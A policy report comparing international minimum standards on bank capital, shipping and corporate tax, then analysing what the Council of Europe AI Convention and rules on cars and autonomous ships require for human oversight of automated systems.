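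The exemption covers financial years from January 2026, but each country still has to write it into national law, which *US Carve-Out From Global Tax Deal Creates Accounting Headaches* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) expected to take several years. Australia's government has budgeted for a loss of A$240 million over five years, a small amount for a country of its size (*Australia Projects $173 Million Hit From US Global Tax Carve-out*, Bloomberg Tax, 2026). *EU Panel Seeks Fixes For 'Imbalances' From Pillar 2 Carveout* (Olivo, 2026) reported in April that a European Parliament committee had complained that the exemption disadvantages European companies.

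### What American companies still pay

American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes wherever they operate, so Ireland can keep collecting its own. They also pay the United States' minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax sets a 14% minimum, but only for their average tax rate across all foreign countries.

Suppose an American group and a German group each earn $100 million in a country with no company tax and another $100 million in a country that taxes it at 28%. Ignoring exclusions, the German group owes a top-up of $15 million on the untaxed profit. The American group has paid an average of 14% across the two countries, so it owes nothing more. If the no-tax country adopts a domestic top-up tax, each group owes that country $15 million.

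The exemption therefore matters most in low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax, and few of those remain. But it also changes what a low-tax country gains by having such a tax. If the island in the earlier example repealed its top-up tax, Adlerberg would pay the €8 million to Germany instead. An American group could save money from the repeal, because no other country would be allowed to collect the tax.

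The agreement makes this harder to exploit. Other states recognise a domestic top-up tax only if it treats all groups alike, so the island can't exempt only the American ones. It could still repeal the tax for everyone, which might be worthwhile if most of its large companies were American. States have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and to look for profits building up in places without a domestic top-up tax. They have also promised to act on any substantial problem, but haven't agreed how.

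### Did the minimum survive?

Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* takes the hopeful view. Bruegel broadly shares it, arguing that the whole system might have unravelled without a deal. The best evidence for it comes from the low-tax countries that the tax originally targeted. Most now charge the minimum, and they have a financial reason to continue. Even with the exemption and the looser treatment of credits, the OECD expects the tax to raise up to $155 billion a year.

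Michel goes further and argues that exempting American companies weakened the tax very little. In the OECD's study, effective rates rose more when American groups were left out, which suggests that the new rules had little effect on those groups. But the study covers 2024, when the temporary protection was still in place, so it can't show what other countries might have collected from American groups after 2025.

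Critics think the minimum has lost its main force because of the exemption for American multinationals. FACT Coalition's *Under U.S. Pressure, OECD Agrees to Deal Allowing Continued Tax Abuse* calls the deal a "regrettable setback", and Funcas' *Global Minimum Tax in Flux* (2025) warned that a minimum that doesn't bind the largest economy could become a patchwork. Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland’s GDP to Trump’s tax conquest* attributes 29% of the world's losses from corporate tax abuse to American multinationals. The figure probably overstates the cost of the exemption, since domestic top-up taxes will recover some of the money.

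The critics have a stronger case about the backstop. It was meant to cover companies whose home country stayed out, but states gave it up for the United States, the most important such country, before they had seriously used it on American companies. Bruegel argues that the EU's market was big enough for its members to apply the backstop to those companies anyway. European governments decided that the revenue did not justify exposing their investors to the taxes Congress was preparing. The backstop still applies to groups from other countries, but the government of any large economy that dislikes it now knows that a threat can work.

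## Which features explain why the three minimums held or gave way?

A large market's backing best explains how the three minimums began, and the loss of that backing explains their worst setbacks. Compliance depended more on whether regulators could detect breaches and whether outsiders were worse off for staying out.

| | Bank capital | Shipping | Minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators measure | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | A ship's equipment, papers and condition | Tax as a share of profit in each country |
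| Who checks | National supervisors, with other regulators reviewing the written rules | Inspectors in the ports a ship visits | Tax authorities in several countries |
| What an outsider loses | Its banks' reputation, and perhaps access to New York and London | Days in port, and eventually the right to enter | Revenue that another country collects |
| Which powerful state wanted the rule | United States and Britain | United States for tanker equipment, western Europe for inspections | United States until 2025, and large European states |
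| What shock preceded it | The debt crisis of 1982 | The *Amoco Cadiz* spill of 1978, for inspections | No single shock, though the pandemic strained budgets |
| Where competition moved | Risk weights, banks' own models and lenders outside the rules | Small registries, seafarers' pay and false flags | Tax credits and subsidies |
| How it later weakened | Governments postponed Basel III | Some tankers avoid inspecting ports, and the carbon price stalled | American companies won an exemption, and credits got easier treatment |

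Each minimum had a powerful sponsor, and in each case competition moved elsewhere, so neither feature can explain why one minimum held better than another. A sponsor may still have been necessary for all three, but only a case without one could show that.

### Does the largest market decide?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that governments with large home markets write the world's rules. In Cato Unbound (2007), he counted only the United States and the European Union as large enough. In his theory, these great powers have a "bargaining core" when there is a set of rules that each of them prefers to no agreement. A Carnegie Council review quotes him as calling this "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance". Without a bargaining core, he expects rival standards or "sham standards", which governments can sign because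 they are too vague to enforce.

The theory fits the start of all three regimes. It also fits shipping's stalled carbon price, which the United States opposed. But its claim that agreement is "sufficient" is too strong. States had agreed for decades to limit the oil that tankers discharged, and most owners ignored the limit. All the large economies also agreed to Basel III, and several then missed its deadline.

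The minimum tax fits poorly with Drezner's claim that agreement between great powers is necessary. The United States rejected the tax in January 2025, a year before winning its exemption, yet most low-tax countries now charge it. Drezner could reply that the exemption was a bargain between great powers and that the tax survived because of it. That is a fair defence, but if both the agreement and the exemption support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. It seems safer to say that a minimum needs a large market to get started and can continue with less support once other states earn something from it.

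Ann Florini, replying to Drezner in Cato Unbound, thought he badly overstated his case by treating only the great powers as important. Shipping partly supports her view, since dockworkers enforced pay agreements that few governments cared about, and insurers and classification societies helped keep illegal tankers out of service. Bach and Newman's *Even Giants* adds that regulatory capacity matters alongside market size. A government needs trained inspectors and legal powers before it can turn away a substandard ship, however many ships use its ports.

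### When other states gain by copying

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, also starts with a dominant market whose regulators adopt a rule for their own reasons. She then asks whether other regulators gain by copying the rule, and whether the dominant market suffers if they don't.

For bank capital, both answers were yes. Regulators copied the 8% rule to reassure lenders, with little political pressure. By 1994, all 129 countries in a survey by the Bank for International Settlements had some capital requirement, and 92% reported weighting assets by risk much as the accord did.

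Money laundering also harmed the United States, but here other countries gained by staying lax, because bank secrecy is worth more when fewer places offer it. In the mid-1990s a Seychelles law promised anonymity and immunity from criminal prosecution to people who invested more than $10 million in approved schemes. Rich countries had to apply pressure, and they did so through the Financial Action Task Force, which they had created in 1989. It reviews countries' laws and warns banks against dealing with the worst offenders.

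Simmons wrote only about finance, but open registries and tax havens are in much the same position as the Seychelles. They earn more when other states are strict, so a published standard alone would not have led them to tighten their rules. Port inspections and top-up taxes did, because they made lax rules less profitable. These incentives explain better than Drezner's theory why the Basel accord could spread without a formal penalty while the other two minimums needed one.

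The delays to Basel III are harder to explain this way. If strict rules make banks look safer, Britain and the EU should not have minded applying them before the United States did. Simmons concedes in a footnote that beyond some level, extra capital costs a bank more than it adds to its reputation. Basel III may have required more capital than that. If so, regulators no longer gained by copying the standard, and the lack of a penalty began to matter.

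### What crises and companies contributed

The Basel accord and Europe's port inspections each followed a crisis, which helps explain their timing. A crisis explains the timing of the minimum tax poorly, since company tax rates had been falling for four decades before governments acted. Crises also don't always lead to new rules. Drezner notes in *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that the United States had at least two significant food scares after 2000. Campaigners were already pressing for stricter rules on genetically modified crops, but the American rules did not change significantly.

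Industry's wish for equal conditions fits Basel best, because American banks had complained that their Japanese rivals were allowed to hold less capital. It does not explain the tanker rules, which most shipping states resisted because of the cost. Loosening the rules for everybody can also satisfy that wish. In the 2020s, European banks' demand for the same treatment as American banks became a reason to postpone the Basel rules. In the tax case, American companies' complaints about how the rules treated their tax credits helped to loosen the minimum.

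### A transaction tax without a dominant market

After the 2008 financial crisis, campaigners called for a small tax on every trade in shares, bonds and derivatives. *Finance Capitalism and Democracy* (Schulmeister, 2021) cites a 2010 poll in which 61% of Europeans supported it. Schulmeister helped design an early version and still defends the idea. The European Commission proposed the tax in 2011, but the G20, a group of large economies, declined to endorse it. According to Reuters' *G20 fails to endorse financial transaction tax*, the United States, Britain and Canada had opposed it from the start because they worried about burdening their banks.

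When the EU could not agree on a financial transaction tax, eleven members, including Germany and France, tried to go ahead without the rest. Baert's *Financial transaction tax (FTT)* gives the proposed minimum rates as 0.1% for most trades and 0.01% for derivatives. The tax would have been hard to escape by trading abroad. A bank based in one of the eleven countries would owe it wherever the trade took place, and any bank would owe it when trading a security from one of those countries. If a bank in Singapore bought €10 million of Siemens shares from a bank in New York, each would owe €10,000.

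Kastner (2017), in *How the financial industry mobilized against the European Financial Transaction Tax*, found that opponents were reluctant to attack the tax openly while memories of the crisis were fresh. In the spring of 2013, as public interest faded, they launched a concerted campaign. Goldman Sachs put the cost to European banks at €170 billion a year. Schulmeister objects that this estimate assumes banks would trade as much as before. He calculates that, on the same assumption, a 0.1% tax on trading in Britain would raise 56% of the country's GDP. The banks had also lost credibility. One lobbyist told Kastner, "When Deutsche Bank complains, people say it must be good." It therefore helped the campaign that manufacturers such as Siemens also opposed the tax.

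Meanwhile France and Italy had introduced narrower national taxes and wanted the common tax to resemble them. Each participant had a veto, and Estonia left the group. The Commission has since announced it will withdraw the proposal. The European Parliament's *A coherent tax framework for the EU's financial sector* (2026) counts at least seven member states with their own uncoordinated transaction taxes.

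The transaction tax failed even though it had momentum from a crisis, public support, an easily measured base and a careful design. The veto can't be the whole reason, since EU governments also needed unanimity to adopt the minimum tax in 2022. A more important difference is that the United States supported the minimum tax at that time but had opposed the transaction tax. The transaction tax also targeted a single well-organised industry, so it would probably have met fierce resistance anyway.

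### Labour clauses that are hard to enforce

Labour standards had American support, but in 1996 the members of the World Trade Organization left the subject to the International Labour Organization (ILO). They also declared that the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question". Governments put labour clauses in smaller trade agreements instead. Miravet and Martinez (2026) report that more than 60% of the agreements signed since 2010 cover labour.

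The United States brought its first formal dispute over such a clause against Guatemala, under a trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. Each country had promised to enforce its own labour laws. To win, the United States had to prove that Guatemala had repeatedly failed to do so and that the failure affected trade.

The CAFTA-DR panel that heard the case required the United States to show only that an employer competing in international trade had gained some advantage. It did not require proof of lower prices, reasoning that this would often be impossible to provide because employers held the cost figures and the panel had no power to demand them. The United States still lost, because the panel accepted that there had been several enforcement failures but found no proof that they had affected trade (Brooks 2022, *Enforcement of labor standards in trade agreements*).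 The decision came in June 2017, nine years after trade unions first complained, according to ILRF's *Wrong Turn for Workers' Rights*. By contrast, a port inspector who finds a broken fire pump can detain the ship that day, without having to show that the owner gained a competitive advantage from it.

Wider evidence on labour clauses is also discouraging. Bazillier and Rana (2025), in *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements*, find no significant effect overall. More legally binding clauses led countries to ratify more ILO conventions but did not reduce reported violations. Violations were lower where an agreement also set up a formal system of cooperation. In a study of 125 countries, Kareem (2024) finds that violations in practice increased under both EU and US agreements, and blames inadequate enforcement.

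Breaches of labour clauses were hard for outsiders to see, and penalties depended on years of litigation. The weakness of these clauses supports the view that treaty design matters even when a large market wants the rule. Design explains much of the success of the tanker rules and the spread of domestic top-up taxes, but not the early success of the Basel accord, which had no formal penalty. It also does not explain the American exemption from the minimum tax, because the tax included a backstop designed for companies whose home country stayed out.

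### How far can a few chosen cases be trusted?

Basel, the shipping conventions and the minimum tax are well known because states agreed on them. Governments have presumably dropped other minimums before anyone named them, and some of those may also have had powerful sponsors. States also prefer to sign rules they expect to keep, so high compliance may only mean that a rule required little. With seven features and three cases, almost any explanation can be made to fit. Comparing the three with the failed transaction tax and labour clauses helps, but those two were chosen for contrast, not at random.

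Simmons's own work shows how easily a theory can be adjusted to fit the evidence. She expected little agreement among regulators on sharing information about securities fraud, because she thought they had no reason to copy one another and the harm to the United States was small. But by the end of 1997, American regulators had more than ninety bilateral agreements and similar arrangements. Simmons concluded that she had probably underestimated the harm. She may be right, but she also admits that such harm is very hard to measure in advance, which makes the estimate easy to revise afterwards.

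Comparisons within a single regime are more reliable because more circumstances stay the same. Tanker owners ignored the discharge limits but installed the ballast tanks, which is good evidence that compliance is better when breaches are easy to see. Peer review led several members of the Basel Committee to correct their rules, but not the EU, and the threat of a top-up tax worked on Guernsey but not on the United States. These two comparisons suggest that a penalty that works on a small state may have little effect on a large one.

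### Stopping the decline, raising standards and protecting the public

A minimum can stop standards from falling without raising them, and even when it does raise them, people may be no safer. After signing binding labour clauses, for example, countries ratified more conventions but did not commit fewer violations.

The evidence indicates that banking standards stopped declining and rose, at least by the accord's own measure, although investors were partly responsible. There is much less evidence that the accords protected the public, since banks that met the minimum still had too little capital in 2008.

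The tanker rules provide the best evidence of protection, because separate ballast tanks directly prevent oily discharge. For shipping safety more generally, inspections seem to raise standards, but the Swedish study of repeat inspections counted defects rather than accidents. It is unclear whether the conventions stopped a general decline in standards, since the larger open registries improved while some strict states relaxed their rules.

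Company tax rates may have stopped falling slightly before the 2021 agreement, so the minimum tax may be only part of the reason they stopped. The OECD's comparison of large corporate groups is stronger evidence that the minimum tax raised effective rates. The public benefits from the extra revenue, but residents of Ireland or Guernsey may gain more than residents of the high-tax countries that had lost profits to those places.

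## What does the Council of Europe AI Convention require, and of whom?

The AI Convention requires states to have rules on overseeing AI, but no article requires the overseer to be human. It covers public bodies in full and lets each state decide how far companies must follow the same rules. It is formally a minimum standard, since any party may adopt stricter rules, but it has no penalty like those in the shipping and tax standards. As of December 2026, it is not yet in force.

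The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) and the court in Strasbourg that enforces it. The Council's members negotiated the AI Convention with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Many articles in the Council of Europe (2024) treaty require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose laws already meet these requirements may not need new ones.

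### Which uses of AI it covers

Each party has to apply the convention to AI that public authorities use and to AI that private firms use on their behalf. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation of the text, this includes government contractors. If the welfare office in the housing benefit example hired Larkfield to decide its claims, the convention would apply to Larkfield's software just as if the office ran it.

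For everything else that companies do with AI, a party only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report says these measures need not include new laws and may be voluntary, so a government could argue that a code of conduct is enough.

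The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with international law. It covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake.

The convention exempts research and development until someone makes the system available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very capable frontier model and test it in-house without the convention applying, even in a state that had chosen to cover companies. It is unclear whether using an unreleased model for the company's own work would count as making it "available for use".

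### Why states may choose how to treat companies

PACE, the Council's assembly of national parliamentarians, had called for a treaty addressed to everyone involved with AI. During the talks, the press reported that the United States, with support from Britain, Canada and others, wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a state chose to include them. The European Commission wanted it to cover them from the start. Under the compromise, parties may not ignore the private sector, but they don't have to hold companies to the same rules as public bodies. The explanatory report does not record these negotiating positions, noting only that the drafters expect states that take the looser option to develop their approach over time.

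The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records three declarations about companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify any.

A party may change its declaration at any time, and nothing in the text prevents it from switching to the looser option. If Norway ratified the convention and then began losing AI firms to Ukraine, it could adopt Ukraine's option without leaving the convention or breaking it.

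This is a serious weakness in a minimum standard meant to prevent undercutting, because the convention is strictest about public bodies and most flexible about the companies that states compete to attract. A company like Larkfield might move to Kyiv if Ukraine's rules were looser, but a welfare office in Oslo can't. The difference is less strange given that the drafters set out to protect human rights. The explanatory report notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI.

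### What "oversight" means in Article 8

Article 8 obliges each party to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". Neither it nor any other article mentions human oversight. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces a December 2023 draft that included "human agency and oversight" in one of several options for the preamble, but the negotiators did not keep the phrase. A preamble creates no duties, but the phrase would have made it easier to argue that "oversight" in Article 8 meant oversight by people.

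The explanatory report gives "oversight" a very broad meaning that includes audits, certification, technical standards, ethical guidelines, supervisory authorities and public education. It also encourages parties to ensure that AI systems have effective oversight, "including human oversight". A state could therefore plausibly satisfy Article 8 with a yearly audit, even if nobody had the power to override a decision or stop the system.

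The drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them as circumstances changed. This has some merit, because a treaty that required a person to approve every AI decision would already be impractical for AI agents, and changing it could take years. But it also makes compliance harder to check than it was for bank capital, where a supervisor could compare a bank's ratio with the 8% minimum. Nobody can tell whether a state's oversight rules are "adequate" without first deciding what the word requires.

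### Safeguards for people affected by AI

Article 15 comes closer to requiring human oversight. Where an AI system significantly affects people's human rights, they must have effective procedural safeguards. According to the explanatory report, these should include human oversight, such as a person reviewing a decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it can't override and should respond to its operator. The people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority. This part of the explanatory report closely follows a passage in the preamble of the EU's AI Act.

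This passage is the fullest account of human oversight in either document, but it is only commentary, and it offers human oversight as an example of a safeguard. A party that preferred another safeguard would have to show that its choice was effective, but not that a person was involved.

Article 14, on remedies, requires each party to ensure that people can complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed". Each party decides what "substantially" means and when an effect on human rights is significant enough for these protections to apply. A government that wanted to avoid the cost of reviews could set both thresholds high.

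The explanatory report also states that the convention does not create any new human rights. Article 15 requires safeguards "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", which differs between parties. The ECHR binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe, but not the United States, Canada or Japan. Two parties could therefore both comply while guaranteeing quite different safeguards, whereas Basel's capital minimum was at least the same number, 8%, in Japan and the United States.

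Article 22 lets every party give people wider protection than the convention requires. A state that makes a caseworker approve every refusal of benefits may keep that rule, but the convention does not stop other states from requiring much less.

### Assessing risks with HUDERIA

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must apply throughout a system's life and include monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Each party decides for itself which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, and must consider whether to ban or suspend them.

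In November 2024 the committee that drafted the convention adopted a method for such assessments, called HUDERIA (from "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment"). The housing benefit software shows how its four parts work together.

The welfare office would first establish what the software is for, how its developers built it, and whom it could harm. This would help it decide whether the system needs a closer look. It would then consult people the software affects, such as claimants and caseworkers. Next, it would rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, how hard it would be to undo, and how likely it is. A wrongful refusal that leaves a family homeless would rank far above a letter that arrives a week late. The office would then plan how to avoid or reduce the worst harms, and how to put things right for people it had failed to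 protect. The plan might require a caseworker to approve refusals but not awards. The office would repeat the exercise when the software or its use changed.

HUDERIA could lead to better oversight than a uniform rule, because it focuses attention on the decisions where mistakes do the most damage. But no state has to use it, and an office that does decides for itself how serious each risk is. An office that is short of caseworkers has a reason to underestimate the risks, as banks did under Basel II. HUDERIA has no equivalent of Basel III's output floor.

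### Could a party drop human review?

A welfare office in a state that is party to the convention could probably let software send refusal letters without a caseworker approving each one, as long as claimants had an effective way to challenge the result. The convention applies in full because the office is a public body. But auditing a sample of decisions would probably satisfy Article 8, and the explanatory report accepts review after a decision as well as before it.

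Suppose the office also hands the complaints to a second program, so that no person ever looks at a refused claim. This would be much harder to defend. A claimant could argue that one program checking another is not an effective safeguard, citing the explanatory report's references to human review, but the government could reply that no article requires a person to hear the complaint. In most of Europe the claimant would have a stronger case under other law, such as the right to a fair hearing in the ECHR.

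For private hiring software, the convention's requirements depend on each party's declaration. The table assumes that an employer lets software reject job applicants without anyone reading their applications, and that Norway and Ukraine have ratified the convention with their current declarations.

| Party | Option for companies | Could it allow this under the convention? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The convention's duties, through the AI Act | Not once the Act's oversight rules for hiring software apply |
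| Norway | The convention's duties | Probably, if applicants had other effective safeguards |
| Ukraine | Other appropriate measures | Probably, and voluntary guidance for employers might be enough |

The EU has the strictest rules, but they come from the AI Act, which it had already passed and can amend without asking the other parties. Ukraine may also adopt strict rules because it is applying to join the EU. In neither case would the convention be the main reason. If Larkfield screened job applicants for employers abroad, it could choose between Norway and Ukraine based on how much human review each required, even if both countries fully complied with the convention.

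### Reports instead of inspections

Each party must have at least one body that oversees compliance with the convention. The body must be independent and impartial, and have the powers, expertise and resources to do its work. Under the explanatory report, it may be part of a government department if it is sufficiently separate from the people it supervises.

Each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of representatives of all the parties. The first report is due within two years of joining and must describe what the party has done about public bodies and companies. Later reports are due "periodically", but the treaty sets no interval. The conference can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations. It has no fixed timetable for meetings.

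Parties that disagree about what the convention requires must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention gives no court or panel the final decision. Any party can leave after about three months' notice.

The convention's reporting requirement is closer to Basel's peer review than to the other two precedents, but it is weaker because the convention does not provide for outside reviewers or published grades. The Conference of the Parties decides what form the reports take, however, and could set up a similar review.

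The convention resembles the shipping and tax arrangements even less. It gives no party the right to inspect or block another country's AI systems, and, unlike the shipping conventions, it does not require parties to hold products from countries outside the treaty to the same rules. It also has no equivalent of the top-up tax. Parties can protect their own markets through national law, as the EU does, but they could do that without a treaty.

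### Why it is not yet in force

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026, in a separate announcement). The Council of Europe's list shows the EU as the only party, and in October the Dutch Treaty Database still showed no change since June. Because the convention had only one ratification in October, the three-month wait means it cannot be in force in December 2026. If four more states ratified it in mid-December, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

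Some websites state that the convention has been in force since 1 November 2025. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) includes an update to this effect, which lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. However, Britain and Norway have only signed the convention, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

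None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, and the EU itself is not a member of the Council of Europe. Unless that changes, the three ratifications required from Council members will have to come from the 15 others that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain. Unlike MARPOL, the convention has no threshold based on how much of the industry it covers, so it could come into force if the EU ratified it along with Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have fewer than 600,000 people.

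### Is a weak treaty worth having?

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which was part of the EU's delegation, warned in March 2024 that states would apply the treaty's provisions differently because they were so general and largely declaratory. Campaigners objected above all to letting each state choose how to address private companies. PACE had also wanted mechanisms to ensure that states implemented the treaty, but it warmly welcomed the draft.

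Defenders of the treaty can point out that courts may use its text in ways its drafters did not spell out. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a scholarly article on the scope of the treaty's obligations, argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. The Strasbourg court could read a right to human review into the ECHR and cite the AI Convention in support. The 46 states party to the ECHR would then have to take the ruling into account, but it would not affect the United States or Japan.

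States can also add stricter rules to a framework convention later. The AI Convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could include human oversight. The 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone required little of states, but two years later they added the Montreal Protocol and its trade ban. The 1992 climate framework convention did not lead to anything as effective. A protocol on human oversight would have to give states a reason to join and comply, because the AI Convention does not.

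The Council's older treaties have attracted countries from far beyond Europe. Its data protection treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981 and has been ratified by all 46 Council members and nine other states. A modernised version from 2018 includes a right concerning purely automated decisions. The Budapest Convention of 2001, on cybercrime, has at least 76 parties, including the United States and Japan. Convention 108 took more than four and a half years to enter into force and the Budapest Convention took 31 months, so the AI Convention's 27-month wait is not unusual.

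Both treaties offered states something in return for joining. Police in Budapest Convention countries get faster help with electronic evidence held abroad, through 24-hour contact points. Under EU law, membership of Convention 108 counts in favour of a country seeking to receive personal data freely from the EU. Even so, no non-European state joined Convention 108 until Uruguay did in 2013. Russia remains a party to it although the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, so a long list of members is poor evidence that they all protect people's data.

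The AI Convention does not yet offer a comparable benefit, and it is harder to join. The 11 states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate it may sign at any time. Any other non-member, including China, India and Brazil, must wait until it is in force and then be invited, which requires the consent of every existing party.

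## Which international rules on human control of machines already exist?

States have written human control into international rules on cars, ships, personal data, finance and weapons, but few of these rules are binding yet. The clearest rule, in a 1968 convention, required every moving vehicle to have a driver, but states relaxed it once cars could drive themselves.

| Field | What the rule asks for | Legal force in late 2026 |
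|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | A driver, or an automated system that meets national law | Binding on the convention's parties |
| Shipping | A master with overall responsibility, possibly on shore | Voluntary, with a binding version planned for 2032 |
| Personal data | Attention to the views of people facing fully automated decisions | Treaty still four ratifications short in May |
| Finance | Human oversight, as one of 12 "sound practices" | Voluntary |
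| Autonomous weapons | "Control and human judgment" | Experts' text, not binding |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | Political statement by the United States and China |

### A driver for every vehicle

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is meant to make national traffic rules similar enough for people to drive safely abroad. Under Article 8, every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", who must be able to control it at all times. The drafters were worried about drunk or careless drivers and had little reason to think about computers, as the article's coverage of people guiding animals suggests.

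Parties must bring their traffic laws into line with the convention, and their police enforce those laws. No international body inspects the parties. One party may take another to the International Court of Justice, but none has done so over this convention. For decades, the driver rule needed little enforcement because cars could not travel far without a driver.

When cars began to brake and steer by themselves, it became unclear whether the driver still controlled them. An amendment in force since March 2016 accepts such systems if they meet UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment kept the requirement that someone be driving.

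A second amendment removed that requirement for some vehicles by adding Article 34bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022 (Verdragenbank, *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis*). The UK government (2021) explains that the article works by "deeming" a vehicle to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system. The system must comply with national technical rules, any international ones that apply, and national law on how the vehicle operates. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's official text, *Amendements à la Convention* (2022), shows that the exception applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets. A driverless minibus that is legal in Germany therefore has no right to enter Poland if Polish law still requires a driver.

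### From a driver on standby to an empty seat

The UN vehicle regulations changed in smaller steps. Under a 1958 agreement, when one country approves a type of vehicle, the others that apply the same regulation accept the approval. In June 2020 states adopted a regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only at speeds up to 60 km/h. The person in the driver's seat could stop steering but had to be ready to take over when the system signalled. When states extended the regulation to lorries and buses, they required equipment that checks whether the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take back control (Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*). A later amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed the system to change lanes (Future Transport-News' *UN regulation increases automated driving speed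 limit to 130km/h*).

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for vehicles with no driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring the vehicles on the road, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

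The new regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the parties six months to object, until at least late January 2027. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to the 1958 agreement, but they supported parallel rules under another agreement, and each country may write those rules into its own law.

Mutual recognition gives countries a good reason to join, because their carmakers need only one approval. It also lets countries undercut each other's standards, because a manufacturer can take its safety case to the least demanding authority. Basel II similarly allowed a government to be lenient about its banks' models. The EU had this problem with ordinary cars. After Volkswagen's emissions scandal in 2015, it gave the European Commission the power to recheck vehicles that national authorities had approved.

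### Did states lower a minimum or update an obsolete rule?

In terms of road safety, "update" seems the better description. In 1968 a human driver was the only way to keep a car under control, so requiring a driver was the same as requiring control. If a system drives more safely than people do, keeping a person at the wheel does not protect anyone, but whether a particular system does so is a separate question. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, cautions that the 2026 rules are a beginning and that the real test will be how the vehicles perform on the road.

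But the amendment also removed a common minimum without replacing it. Article 34bis sets no level of safety and does not require anyone to supervise the vehicle, even remotely, so a party with lax national rules complies as fully as one with strict rules. The lack of a minimum matters less for cars than it would for banks, because the territorial limit means a country with lax rules mostly endangers people on its own roads.

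Competition may have played some part. The eight governments that proposed the article, including France, Sweden and Russia, gave legal certainty as their reason (United Nations (2020)). But by then the American company Waymo was already running driverless cars in Arizona. The United States is not a party to the 1968 convention, and Waymo was able to operate even though the country belongs to a 1949 convention that also calls for a driver. Governments with their own carmakers had an obvious reason not to let an old treaty hold them back, although they would probably have wanted to change the rule eventually even without foreign rivals.

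The new rule is also harder to check. A police officer can see whether someone is in the driver's seat, but only specialists can judge whether a safety case is sound. States made tanker rules easier to enforce by moving from a performance rule to an equipment rule, but with cars they have moved in roughly the opposite direction.

How far this applies to AI oversight depends on why a state wants a human involved. If caseworkers review housing benefit refusals only to catch errors, the requirement will seem as outdated as the one for a driver once software makes fewer errors than they do. But a claimant may also want to explain a hardship to someone who can be held responsible for the decision, and more accurate software doesn't meet that need. If a treaty required human review without stating the reason, each government could decide for itself when that reason no longer applied.

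### A captain on shore

States have so far kept people in charge of ships but allowed them to do the job from elsewhere. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers. It does not explicitly require them to be on board, although its drafters no doubt assumed they would be.

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the MASS Code, a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. These ships must be as safe as conventional ones and must still comply with SOLAS (IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*). The master keeps overall responsibility in all circumstances, even when not on board (CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026)). The code also places duties on remote operators, who may work on the ship or in a control centre on shore. While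 preparing the code, IMO committees agreed that the master should have the means to intervene when necessary and that a ship should have only one master at a time.

Intervening may be difficult in practice. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, examines a draft that defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems can control it without human assistance or interaction. If such a ship loses its satellite link, the master is responsible for a vessel that nobody on shore can steer. The rule usefully guarantees that someone is answerable for the ship, but it does not guarantee control while the link is down.

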